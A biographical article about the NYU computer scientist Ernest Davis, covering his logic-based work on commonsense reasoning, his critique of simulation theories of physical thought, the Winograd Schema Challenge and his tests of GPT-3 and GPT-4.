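# Ernest Davis: computer scientist of commonsense reasoning at New York University

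## Who is Ernest Davis, and how has his career run?

Ernest Davis is a professor of computer science at the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, part of New York University (NYU). Since the early 1980s he has worked on automating commonsense reasoning, which means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, space, time and people that almost any adult can draw. A wider public knows him as a critic of inflated claims about AI. His *Writings for a general audience* lists pieces for the *New York Times*, the *New Yorker* and *WIRED*, most of them written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He has also reviewed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people.

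Writers on AI cite him largely because he was studying these abilities decades before anyone could hold a conversation with a chatbot. *CommonWhy* (2026), a dataset for testing how well language models reason about causes, still cites the survey of commonsense reasoning that he and Marcus published in 2015. His publisher calls him one of the world's leading scientists on the subject, though publishers tend to praise their authors. His election in 2025 as a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, is better evidence. AAAI elected him for his contributions to automated commonsense reasoning, "particularly spatial and physical reasoning", and his "writings explaining AI to a general audience". He is the only one of the sixteen Fellows elected that year whose citation mentions writing for the public. A committee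 of existing Fellows chooses new ones, usually on a record of ten years or more, so the election is a fair measure of his standing among researchers, though not of whether his predictions about AI came true.

### Some basic ideas

*Error correction in large-scale cognitive maps*, Davis's 1988 paper about robots, gives a typical example of commonsense reasoning. A driver who sees a traffic light ahead concludes that there is probably a crossroad there. Hardly anyone has to learn this as a rule, and the conclusion is sometimes wrong because some lights are at pedestrian crossings.

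Knowledge representation is the branch of AI concerned with writing knowledge in a form that a program can draw conclusions from. For example, a simple program can work out train connections from a table of stations and times, but not from a photograph of the same table.

For much of his career Davis has written knowledge down in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, using "all" and "some". The driver's rule might look like this:

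∀x [TrafficLight(x) → ∃y (Crossroad(y) ∧ At(x, y))]

The formula means that for every x, if x is a traffic light, then there is some y such that y is a crossroad and x is at y. A formal theory assumes some statements of this kind, called axioms, and other statements follow from them by proof. If the formula above is an axiom and a robot's camera reports a traffic light, a program can prove that there is a crossroad. But the driver's rule has exceptions, which "every" does not allow. Davis's paper treats the rule as a default inference, a conclusion that is reasonable to draw until there is evidence against it, and first-order logic has no built-in way to express "usually".

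Practitioners of corpus-based learning instead build a system by finding statistical patterns in large collections of text or other data, without writing any rules. For example, developers can give a spam filter thousands of messages that people have sorted into junk and ordinary mail, and the program finds which words are typical of each. Developers of a large language model (LLM) apply this approach on an enormous scale. They train the model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, so that after "she stopped at the red" it gives "light" a high probability. The resulting program can answer questions and carry out tasks.

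### From mathematics to Yale

Davis studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1976 he was a Putnam Fellow, a title given to the five highest scorers in a yearly mathematics competition for North American students. He graduated in 1977 and, according to his online vita, spent the next two years as a program analyst in the computer graphics department of CE Lummus, an engineering firm in Bloomfield, New Jersey.

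By 1980 he was at Yale University on a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and he later held one from IBM. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Ernest Simon Davis* lists Drew McDermott as his supervisor. McDermott's 1978 paper "Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation without Denotation!" argues roughly that a researcher who invents a notation for knowledge should be able to state what its symbols stand for. Davis calls the paper seminal in *Surveys and commentary* and keeps a copy on his site because the usual link is broken. He followed its advice in his doctoral work, *Representing and Acquiring Geographic Knowledge*, which he finished in 1984.

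### MERCATOR and the half-known town

The thesis was about how a person or a robot gets to know a place too large to see all at once. People learn a town street by street, and their knowledge includes gaps, rough distances and a few mistakes. Kuipers (1978) had interviewed about fifty adults, asking them to solve route-finding problems, describe cities and draw sketch maps. An ordinary map with exact coordinates is a poor way to store such knowledge, because someone who knows only that the church is north of the bridge, perhaps half a mile away, cannot give its coordinates without claiming to know more than they do.

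Davis's answer was a program called MERCATOR. It took a sequence of scene descriptions, like those a robot's vision system might produce as the robot moved about, and built a cognitive map, a stored record of the shapes and positions of features in the world. In *The Mercator Representation of Spatial Knowledge*, Davis (1983) described each object by a set of polygons and its boundary by a set of directed edges, which are line segments with a beginning and an end. Other edges connected objects and gave their relative positions.

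Measurements in such a map carry a margin of error. If the church is between 300 and 500 metres from the bridge, and the station is between 200 and 400 metres from the church, then the station could be anywhere from right beside the bridge to 900 metres away. Narrowing this down requires some information about direction. With dozens of objects, the constraints affect one another, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that every known method takes impractically long on the worst cases. MERCATOR therefore used shortcuts. One was hill-climbing, which starts from a guess and keeps any small change that improves the fit. Another was Monte Carlo search, which tries out random possibilities. Neither is logically sound, and Davis later wrote that they tend to add information to the map that may not be correct.

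McDermott's influence is clearest in the semantics. Davis gave MERCATOR's notation truth conditions, which are rules that determine which states of the world would make a given map correct. It is hard to state when a simplified outline correctly represents a shape. For example, if the outline of a lake leaves out a long, thin inlet, every point on the outline is close to the real shore and the area is nearly right, but the shore at the far end of the inlet is a long way from anything on the outline. In the 1988 paper, Davis listed five criteria for correctness and showed with sketches that a shape can meet some and fail others. If two parts of a program use different criteria, they will interpret the same map in conflicting ways.

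That paper also contains his frankest account of MERCATOR's weaknesses. He found that a small error, once in the map, "spread itself around the map amazingly quickly", though he allowed that his program may have been unusually fragile. He gives the example of a driver who remembers that the turning for Maple Lane is opposite a gas station. If the gas station has been pulled down, the driver goes past the turning without noticing and places everything seen afterwards on the wrong side of it. Davis thought a major limitation of MERCATOR was that it failed to distinguish recognising an object that was in view a moment ago, which is easy, from recognising a place from an earlier visit, which is much less reliable.

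Researchers already had general-purpose methods for correcting errors. They could record which beliefs rested on which others and withdraw the dependent ones, or they could attach probabilities to everything. Davis argued that neither was enough. A robot that tracks its own position depends on nearly every measurement it has ever made, so when a contradiction turns up, almost anything could be to blame, and revising a judgement from three hours ago may mean recomputing every change since. What helps is knowledge of the particular subject. After fifteen minutes many of the parked cars on a street will still be there, after a week the buildings will be, and after five hundred years only the lie of the land. In the absence of other news, Davis suggested, the chance that nothing has changed can be taken to fall off exponentially with time,

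P(unchanged after time t) = e^(−λt)

where the rate λ is high for cars and very low for hills. He also suggested keeping chains of inference short, so that errors could not travel far, or else giving up the search for the original mistake and simply adjusting the map to something plausible.

The paper discusses the problem without offering a complete algorithm, so it cannot show that these remedies work. It does show an early form of Davis's lasting conviction that general machinery for reasoning achieves little without detailed knowledge of the subject. The work on maps was still being cited two decades later, when Remolina and Kuipers (2003) listed Davis's 1983 paper and a 1984 article by McDermott and Davis among the computational theories of the cognitive map that account for incomplete knowledge of space. A book with the same title as the thesis, *Representing and acquiring geographic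 knowledge* (1986), presented the theory to psychologists and geometers as well as AI researchers.

### New York University

Davis joined NYU as an assistant professor in 1983, the year before he received his doctorate from Yale. He became an associate professor in 1989 and a full professor in 2008, and has stayed at NYU throughout.

Davis's research grants show how steady his interests were. He lists nine from the NSF. The first, for $50,000 in December 1984, was for "Reasoning about Shape and Function", and the second was for physical and spatial reasoning with solid objects. The next two were for perception and planning, one of them shared with Leora Morgenstern, his former student and later his co-author. He then returned to physical reasoning, with grants for the subject in general from 1993, for reasoning across different scales from 1996, for loosely constrained systems of rigid objects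 from 2001, and for elementary science from 2006. These eight grants total about $1.43 million over a quarter of a century, a modest sum that suits work done mainly with pencil and paper. After a gap of eleven years, the ninth grant, which ran from 2021 to 2024, paid for an "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers who disagree design experiments together. Davis worked with the psychologist Todd Gureckis of NYU and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT on how people reason about physical events.

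Eleven students have earned doctorates under him, two of them with joint supervision. (The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only eight, omitting Pasquale Caianiello, Jen-Lung Chiu and Paul Bethe.) The first two finished in September 1988: Morgenstern, with a thesis on the logic of knowledge, action and communication, and Leo Joskowicz, who worked on how the shapes of a machine's parts determine what it does. Later theses covered the game of Go, planning in continuous time, data mining, web search and, in 2021, computer bridge. More recently, his master's student Wei Peng evaluated the common sense of language models in 2019, and another, Phakphum Artkaew, did so across several languages in 2025.

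Davis has also held several editorial posts. He was book reviews editor of *IEEE Expert* from 1994 to 1998, an area editor of *ACM Transactions on Computational Logic* from 2008 to 2014, and an associate editor of *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal of the field, from 2016 to 2020. In 2001 he, Morgenstern, Raymond Reiter and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, co-chaired a symposium on putting common sense into logic.

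By then most of the field had turned from symbolic reasoning to corpus-based learning. Davis (2022), in *What has surprised me in computer technology*, dates the victory of corpus-based learning to the decade after 1990 and calls it decisive by 2000. He writes that he did not anticipate it at all and still finds it "extremely counterintuitive". In 1995 the computer scientist David McAllester came into his office and showed him Infoseek, an early search engine, and nothing in his professional life has astonished him more. He went on to teach a graduate course on web search seven times. In 2010 he would have bet long odds against a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* within ten years; IBM's Watson won it in 2011. Few critics of AI have published a list of their own surprises. Davis wrote his from memory long afterwards, and he grants that there may be some truth in the charge of hindsight.

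In the same essay, Davis wrote that when he started out, he and his colleagues hoped AI would help to explain language and human thought and lead to a theory of science comparable to what Whitehead and Russell had begun for mathematics. He was disappointed that little of this happened. On its current track, he wrote, the field might reach human-level AI without learning anything significant about language, science, rationality or the human mind.

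His other books are *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge* (1990), a textbook on linear algebra and probability for computer scientists (2012), a privately published collection of light verse (2017), and *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with Marcus. He also edited a volume on the philosophy of mathematics with his father, Philip J. Davis. According to the bookseller Wristers' page *Ernest Davis*, the linear algebra book grew out of a course he taught at NYU. Since 1992 he has written nearly fifty book reviews for *SIAM News*, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, on subjects from Archimedes and Jane Austen to facial recognition.

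Davis is still teaching. His NYU web page, *Ernest Davis*, lists Basic Algorithms as his current course, with classes on Monday and Wednesday mornings. He holds his office hours online.

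## How did Davis try to put everyday knowledge into logic?

Davis took his programme from two older researchers. In the late 1950s John McCarthy proposed that programs should reason from everyday facts written in formal logic. Two decades later Pat Hayes, in his "Naive Physics Manifesto", called for one large formal theory of everything that ordinary people know about the physical world. Davis (1998), in *The Naive Physics Perplex*, observed that later researchers had mostly worked instead on microworlds, which are simplified settings that cover a small range of events, such as pouring water from jugs. Most of Davis's own work also uses microworlds.

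### The method

Davis begins with a small domain, or microworld, and collects problems in it whose answers seem obvious. For example, a coin sealed in a tin will still be there after someone shakes the tin. He then decides what the microworld contains, such as objects, times and regions of space, and defines a formal language for talking about it. He uses that language to write axioms that are true in the microworld and to describe the problem. Finally, he proves that the obvious answer follows. In practice he goes back and forth between these steps, because writing axioms tends to turn up new problems.

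The proof tests whether the axioms contain enough knowledge. If a step cannot be proved from them, people must know something that the axioms leave out. A successful proof does not show that people reason this way or that a computer could find the proof quickly. No ready-made set of everyday problems is confined to one domain, so the researchers have to choose the problems on which they test their own theory.

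In his 1990 book, *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*, Davis tried to cover the whole field this way. Its chapters deal with plausible reasoning, quantities, time, space, physics, minds, plans and goals, and society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* recommends it as one of two book-length treatments of formalising common sense.

### A coin in a sealed tin

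*Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information* (Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, 2017) is the clearest example of the method. It presents a theory of boxes, bottles, bags and other containers, set in a microworld with six kinds of entity: times, regions, objects, sets of objects, actions and histories. A history, an idea taken from Hayes, is a region that can change over time, such as the space that a moving tin fills or the hollow inside it. Objects in this microworld never break, merge or disappear.

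One of the paper's five sample inferences is that anything inside a rigid closed container stays inside. The proof for the coin and the tin relies mainly on four facts, given here in simplified notation. Place(t, o) is the region that object o fills at time t, Path(o) is the history of those regions, and Slice(t, h) is the region that history h fills at time t.

1. Two different objects never overlap.

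   ∀t, p, q [p ≠ q → ¬Overlap(Place(t, p), Place(t, q))]

2. Objects move continuously, without jumping from place to place.

   ∀o, t₁, t₂ [t₁ < t₂ → Continuous(t₁, t₂, Path(o))]

3. If a rigid object has a cavity, the cavity moves with the object and stays sealed.

   ∀o, r, t₁, t₂ [Rigid(o) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ Cavity(r, Place(t₁, o)) → ∃c (Sealed(t₁, t₂, c, Path(o)) ∧ Slice(t₁, c) = r)]

4. Anything that moves continuously from inside a sealed cavity to outside it must overlap the material of the container on the way.

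   ∀c, b, h, t₁, t₂ [Sealed(t₁, t₂, c, b) ∧ Continuous(t₁, t₂, h) ∧ Slice(t₁, h) ⊆ Slice(t₁, c) ∧ ¬(Slice(t₂, h) ⊆ Slice(t₂, c)) → ∃t (t₁ < t < t₂ ∧ Overlap(Slice(t, h), Slice(t, b)))]

(The full version of the last axiom also requires h to stay in one connected piece, as every object in the microworld does.)

Suppose the tin is rigid and the coin is in its cavity at noon. By fact 3, the cavity lasts until one o'clock, wherever the tin goes. Now suppose the coin is not in the cavity at one o'clock. By fact 2, the coin moved continuously, so by fact 4 it overlapped the tin at some moment. But the coin and the tin are different objects, since the coin started out in the tin's cavity and a cavity never overlaps the material around it. Fact 1 therefore rules out the overlap. This is a contradiction, so the coin is still in the tin at one o'clock.

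The argument holds regardless of the tin's shape, the coin's size, or what else is in the tin. It also holds whether somebody carried the tin upstairs or threw it across the room. New information cannot overturn the conclusion, though it can overturn the default inferences in Davis's work on maps. The same proof also works in other directions. If the coin turns up outside, for example, then the tin was not rigid.

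The proof's conclusion is certain only because nothing in the microworld ever breaks, whereas a real tin could be cut open.

The axioms are abstract so that they can cover cases that look quite different. For example, one can prove that water in a kettle with its lid on can leave only through the spout by treating the kettle, the lid and an imaginary cork in the spout as a closed container. Water that leaves must cross the container's boundary, and it cannot pass through metal, so it must pass through the place where the cork would be. The proof uses a rule about histories because a rule about physical boxes would not apply to an imaginary cork.

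### Three hundred steps to put something in a box

The whole theory has 72 axioms, 78 definitions and 107 symbols besides the names of the six kinds of entity. Its longest proof takes 300 steps to show that, under suitable conditions, a person can put a small object into an open container and take their hand out, leaving the object behind. Most of the steps establish that things not involved in the action stay as they were. People assume this almost without noticing, but a proof must justify it for each object at each stage. Davis and colleagues expected proofs to be shorter in a working system, which could store common intermediate results instead of deriving them every time.

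The team checked its proofs with SPASS, a program that proves theorems in first-order logic. New York University's *Reasoning about Containers* page credits Frazier-Logue with this work, which built on earlier work by two other students. The team had hoped to check the proofs in large chunks, but gaps were so frequent that they often had to run SPASS on one step at a time. Checking took months and uncovered about half a dozen mistakes in the axioms. Most were trivial, but one proof needed an extra axiom. The checking is good evidence that the final proofs are sound, but not that a program could have found them, since people had written them out first.

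It is harder to be sure that the axioms describe the intended world. The paper points out that every axiom holds in a "ridiculous" world that contains one person and no times or places. It also sketches more sensible worlds that fit each of its sample problems. It could not prove that every reasonable problem would be consistent with the theory, partly because it is unclear what "reasonable" should mean.

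Davis had already written two more detailed theories of narrower subjects. In *Pouring Liquids* (2008), he proved that if someone lifts a pitcher over a pail and tilts it until the space below the spout is too small for the liquid, some of the liquid ends up in the pail. The formal proof doesn't specify the exact shape of either vessel, and it fills an 18-page online appendix. The theory leaves out splashes, pressure and viscosity. It also gives wrong predictions for liquid flowing down a channel, which Davis thought was probably its most important gap. His *Errata* (2010) corrects a published axiom defining an open box, which had left out a condition and so counted some parts of the box's own material as its inside.

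*How Does a Box Work?* (2011) is about loading objects into an open box and carrying it somewhere else. Davis did not specify the number or shapes of the objects, only that the box is much larger than all of them together. The objects may topple or slide about on the way. The proof takes up another 20 pages online. Davis had hoped to include unloading the box, but found it too difficult to identify conditions that guarantee a person can get everything out. He admitted that the practical uses of a theory of boxes would not justify the labour of writing or reading the paper, but defended the work as a step towards a general theory of everyday physics.

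Davis drew freely on set theory, geometry and real analysis for both theories, with little regard for whether a computer could use the result. In the container paper, he and his co-authors used simpler axioms that apply to many more materials, and accepted that they could prove less about each.

### Knowing what other people know

The box and container theories allow for only one person. Most everyday plans involve several people and often depend on what somebody knows. Davis worked on reasoning about such plans with Morgenstern, who had written her thesis on the subject. They taught a tutorial on the logic of knowledge in 1993 and published "A First-Order Theory of Communication and Multi-Agent Plans" in 2005.

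Such a theory is needed even for simple plans. For example, Ann might want to telephone Bob without knowing his number, but know that Carol knows it. She can plan to ask Carol and then dial. A theory that requires her to specify every action in advance would reject this good plan, because she does not yet know which digits she will press. Proving that the plan works requires axioms about what Carol knows, whether she will answer, and what Ann will know after Carol answers.

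Logicians commonly treat knowledge in terms of possible situations. Ann knows that a statement is true if it is true in every situation compatible with what she knows:

Knows(a, p, s) ↔ ∀w [Compatible(a, s, w) → True(p, w)]

Before the conversation, Bob's number varies across the compatible situations. Carol's answer rules out every situation in which the number is wrong. Definitions like this let a researcher reason about knowledge in first-order logic, and so combine facts about minds and objects in one proof.

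The proofs are again long. According to Davis's vita, he and Morgenstern needed two online appendices, of 7 and 16 pages. Davis also contributed many of the challenge problems that researchers share on the Commonsense Reasoning website. He thought very few of them could be solved without considerable simplification. One exception was "The Surprise Birthday Present".

### Do people have a physics engine in their heads?

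An obvious alternative to these axioms is to simulate what happens. A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, starts with a complete description of a scene and calculates how the scene will look a fraction of a second later. It repeats this step until it has calculated the whole course of events. If the starting positions are uncertain, a programmer can run the engine many times, varying the positions slightly, and count how often each outcome occurs.

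Davis doubted the value of predicting events by step-by-step physical simulation long before the method became popular in psychology. In *A logical framework for commonsense predictions of solid object behaviour* (1988), he argued that a system's behaviour over a long period may be much simpler than its behaviour from instant to instant. A dropped spoon spins, bounces and slides in ways that depend on its exact shape, but within a few seconds it is lying on the floor nearby. A physics engine has to calculate every bounce to predict that outcome, even though the outcome hardly depends on them.

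In 2013 the psychologists Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand the physical world largely by running approximate simulations of this sort. They showed participants towers of blocks and asked whether and in which direction each would fall. The answers fitted a model that applied Newton's laws with some uncertainty about where the blocks were. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015), Davis and Marcus accepted that people sometimes simulate, but argued that simulation is at most a small part of how they reason. They argued that people draw many conclusions that a simulation cannot reach or reaches very inefficiently, and that people make large systematic errors that an accurate simulation would not make.

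Some of their best evidence comes from researchers who favour simulation. Kevin Smith and colleagues asked people which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first. A simulation model fitted most of the answers. But when the obstacles ensured that the ball would reach one target first whatever path it took, people answered much sooner than the model predicted. They seem to have noticed that the ball was trapped, which is the kind of inference the container axioms support.

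In another experiment, people did very badly when they drew the path a pendulum bob takes after its string is cut, but they were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch it. Davis and Marcus argue that such differences make it less useful to say that people apply a correct physical theory, because one must also know when they will apply it. A defender of simulation can reply that people simulate the motion correctly but are bad at drawing the result.

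Davis and Marcus made a similar case about AI programs in 2016, and the container paper gives two examples from it. Predicting by pure simulation that sand will stay in a closed can requires knowing the shape and position of every grain and tracing every collision, whereas the proof about the coin also covers sand. Someone who finds a mound of green glop on a beach cannot simulate what will happen if they kick it, because they do not know what it is, but they know it will not turn into a hummingbird. The examples show that exact simulation is a poor way to reach some conclusions, but not that people use anything like axioms instead. Davis and colleagues claimed only that people need knowledge and concepts in some ways similar to those in the paper.

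Davis then helped to look for errors that no simulation of this kind should produce. "Broken Physics" (2020), by Ethan Ludwin-Peery, Neil Bramley, Davis and Todd Gureckis, reports a conjunction fallacy in physical reasoning. A person commits this fallacy by judging that two events together are more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose someone simulates a scene a hundred times, and a ball hits the wall in sixty of the runs. The runs in which it hits the wall and then knocks over a cup are among those sixty, so there can't be more than sixty of them. Anyone who uses the same runs to estimate how likely each outcome is will never commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

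Defenders of simulation have a possible explanation for the fallacy. Battaglia and his co-authors described the mental engine as approximate, trading precision for speed, and Smith's group allowed that people may sometimes reason without simulating. People could rate the longer story as more likely if they simulate afresh for each question and follow only the objects it mentions. Random noise alone would not explain the fallacy, since it would make people err about equally often in both directions. The fallacy is therefore strong evidence against a complete and faithful engine, but much weaker evidence against a rough and selective one. The same four authors published another paper on the limits of simulation in 2021, and later that year Davis and Gureckis began their adversarial collaboration with Tenenbaum.

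### Why the axioms did not scale

The main objection to Davis's programme is that nobody has written enough axioms by hand to give a machine general common sense. Davis and colleagues spent about three person-months on their theory, which had about 150 axioms and definitions. At the same rate, they wrote, a theory of 200,000 axioms would take 250 person-years, though their figures give about 333. They called the task large but imaginable, and compared it with the work of the biologists who have identified some 1.5 million species of animals one at a time.

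The comparison is not very reassuring, because a new axiom may conflict with old ones or change what follows from them, whereas a biologist can describe a new beetle without revising the description of every other beetle. The authors admitted that nobody knew how much of common sense 200,000 axioms would cover. They also thought that Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense by hand, had almost certainly taken more labour than this already. Yet in 2015 Davis and Marcus still described progress in the field as "frustratingly slow" in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*.

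The container theory also lacked a program that could use it. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, offered the theory as a remedy for the mistakes of GPT-2, an early language model that gave the right answer about a kettle only some of the time, so he was comparing an unreliable program with a theory that had not been implemented. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (2022), which shares its title with a senior thesis that Zhuoran Zeng wrote under Davis, describes a working reasoner for a much simpler world of containers, in which people always load things carefully and nothing spills. Reasoning about flexible containers such as string bags was still unexplored.

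Despite these difficulties, Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, a survey of more than seventy pages, calls commonsense reasoning "in principle a central problem in artificial intelligence", though a very difficult one. He made his clearest case for using logic in the paper on boxes, where he argued that AI researchers had often made quick progress by avoiding common sense, but that nobody would build a general intelligence that way. He also argued that notations without a well-defined meaning lead to muddle. In the container paper, he and his co-authors accepted that a machine must ultimately be able to learn about the world by watching and acting in it, as children do, but thought it important to work out first what it needed to learn.

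Most of the field went ahead without that analysis. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Lukasiewicz, Davis and colleagues, recounts how language models beat a test of common sense that Davis had helped to run. It describes research on commonsense reasoning as a "rapidly shrinking fraction" of AI research and adds that successful applications almost always avoided the issue.

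In his 2022 essay, Davis wrote that he had not foreseen the triumph of corpus-based learning, but that after it, most of the individual successes did not seem like huge further surprises to him. He stressed how much they depended on the World Wide Web, whose rapid growth had also astonished him. Without it, nobody would have had enough text and pictures to train the systems.

Part of his disappointment with AI concerned psychology. He and his colleagues had expected the two fields to advance together, with programs testing whether a theory of thinking was sufficient. They had also hoped that computational work on learning would solve the philosophical problem of induction. Davis saw some gains. Psychologists now treat computational models of the mind as respectable, and linguists can analyse very large collections of text. But he took what he called a "jaundiced view" that the details of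 such models had misled psychologists more than helped them.

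## What did Davis find when he tested machines for understanding?

Davis's proofs tested whether a theory contained enough everyday knowledge, not whether a machine had it. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge to test machines for such knowledge, and Davis wrote most of the questions.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test, as an alternative to the Turing test. A machine passes the Turing test if people who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human being. They disliked this test's reliance on deception, since a machine has to invent personal details, such as its height and parents, to pass. Programs in Turing-style contests also often got by on jokes and changes of subject, which a multiple-choice test does not allow.

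### A test made of pronouns

In the best-known schema, a trophy won't fit into a brown suitcase "because it's too big". Almost everyone says "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase.

The changed word is meant to defeat shortcuts. For example, a program that always matches a pronoun to the nearest noun will give the same answer for both sentences, so it will get one right and the other wrong. Because the test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, that program would score only 50% on average. To do better, it seemed, a program would need to know that an object fits in a container only if the container is bigger.

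Levesque and his co-authors also ruled out pairs that word associations could settle. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills are never pregnant. They wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that statistics from a large collection of text would not reveal the answers. Their strongest claim was that anything answering a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking as people do. They settled for the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. They expected a winning program to need commonsense knowledge, but wrote "so be it" if statistical methods worked better.

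Good schemas were hard to write. Davis produced most of the collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and writing about three schemas an hour. Many promising ideas failed. One was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]," which failed because "foolish mistake" is such a common phrase that it gives away the answer.

In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that clever engineers would find brute-force tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

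### From guessing to 90 per cent

The only contest took place in 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six programs. The first round had 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published books, and the second was to use true Winograd schemas. A program had to score at least 90% in both rounds to be eligible for the $25,000 prize. The best first-round score was 58%, after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input, and the worst was 32%. No program qualified for the second round, so the organisers did not hold it. People found such questions easy. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016), 21 participants gave the intended answer 91% of the time, and the organisers then kept only the questions on which people reliably agreed.

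Three years later Vid Kocijan, a graduate student at Oxford, and his colleagues further trained BERT, a language model from Google, on pronoun problems. Davis remembers an email from Kocijan in May 2019 announcing a score of 75%. The published scores are 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences and 74.7% on a related set called WNLI, so Davis was probably remembering the WNLI result. By November another team had reached 90.1% on the standard set. In most studies people score between 90% and 96% on such questions.

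Davis says the email made him "jump out of [his] seat". Until then, he had been telling everyone he knew that the challenge was safe until language researchers "repented and turned to knowledge-based methods". He now says he was "way overconfident". This is his clearest failed prediction, and he was wrong about both the method and the date.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis, Levesque's other co-author Morgenstern, and two colleagues considered what had gone wrong with the test. They concluded that it was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that because people use everyday knowledge to interpret a pronoun, a machine must do so too. They had also relied on a narrow set of sentences, with only one about what people know of each other's beliefs. Some of the questions were flawed, since simple word patterns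 were enough to solve 37 of the 273.

One objection is that Davis and his co-authors discounted their test only after machines had passed it, and that the models may have picked up some of the knowledge it was meant to detect. Hofstadter's warning partly answers this, because he gave it eight years before machines passed the test. Davis and his co-authors also cite experiments by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, in which scores dropped sharply under stricter marking and better controls. But they acknowledge that those experiments covered models trained specially for the task. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 88.3% without such training.

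*Dialectical language model evaluation* (Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) provides better evidence of inconsistency. The researchers questioned chatbots in conversation, asking for reasons and trying variations. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, got both halves of the trophy schema wrong, although the example had been widely available on the web for years. When asked what was too small, it chose the trophy and gave as its reason that the trophy was the subject of the sentence. The researchers featured GPT-3.5 partly because it made more mistakes than other models they tried, so their example shows that a model could score well on benchmarks and still make bad errors, but it doesn't show how common those errors were.

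### Gary Marcus and *Rebooting AI*

Marcus was a psychologist at NYU when he and Davis began writing together. In January 2013 they published their first joint piece, a review of a book by the forecaster Nate Silver, on the *New Yorker*'s website. Later that year they published a paper on whether probabilistic models of human thought were as robust as their supporters believed. Their articles on common sense and on mental simulation followed, and in 2019 they published the book *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*.

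The book's main claim is that AI based on deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, is too narrow and brittle to trust. Such a system may do well on cases like those it was trained on and then fail badly on an unusual one. Marcus and Davis proposed combining learning with explicit knowledge of time, space, causes and people, and with methods for reasoning from that knowledge. Davis had been writing theories of this kind by hand, an approach that deep learning had overtaken.

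The criticism that AI was narrow has held up less well than the criticism that it was unreliable. Within four years a single language model could write programs, translate and answer questions about chemistry without a hand-written theory of containers. In May 2023 Davis gave a talk in Bamberg titled "Reconsidering Rebooting".

### Testing language models by hand

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis published an article on GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*, subtitled "OpenAI's language generator has no idea what it's talking about". They gave the model the openings of short stories and judged its continuations. In one story a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. The model also failed on an example from Eugene Charniak's 1972 work, one of the earliest attempts to program a computer to understand stories.

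Critics replied that such failures did not last. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed errors that Marcus had publicised, found that newer models avoided many of them, and bet that larger models would continue the trend. Marcus answered that fixing particular examples did not remove the underlying weakness. He and Davis had already argued in 2020 that even when GPT-3 got a question right, users could not know in advance which wording would work. In "How Not to Test GPT-3" (2023), they added that a model may do well on a published question because the question was in its training data.

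Both sides had a point. An isolated blunder proves that a system is unreliable, but it is a poor guide to how often the system fails or what its successor will do. Giving successive models the same questions is more informative, and Davis did this with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin.

Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, wrote 105 new problems in science and mathematics at high-school and college level. They prepared the questions and answers before testing anything, and started a new chat for almost every problem. GPT-4 had the help of one of two tools: Wolfram Alpha, which does calculations and looks up scientific data, or Code Interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. The problems came in three sets:

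- 32 "arbitrary numerical" problems by Davis, each a fairly tedious calculation from a random collection of details;
- 53 "calculation-free" problems, also by Davis, which a person could answer with a map or a reference book and no arithmetic;
- 20 "motivated numerical" problems by Aaronson, which he meant to be interesting in themselves.

(They dropped one other problem when they discovered that its correct answer was unknown to mathematics.)

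One calculation-free question concerns a man who says that he lives 10 miles from Lake Michigan, that Beth also lives 10 miles from Lake Michigan, and that the two of them live 100 miles apart. Could he be telling the truth? He could, because the lake is hundreds of miles long. GPT-4 answered no with either tool. It seems to have applied the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle cannot be longer than the other two together:

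d(Joe, Beth) ≤ d(Joe, lake) + d(lake, Beth) = 20 miles

The rule would hold if the lake were a single point. However, GPT-4 correctly found the probability that a random point in a 100-dimensional box lies close to the boundary, a problem many students would find hard. Davis and Aaronson rated its overall performance as that of a middling undergraduate, but stressed that its strengths and weaknesses did not match any student's.

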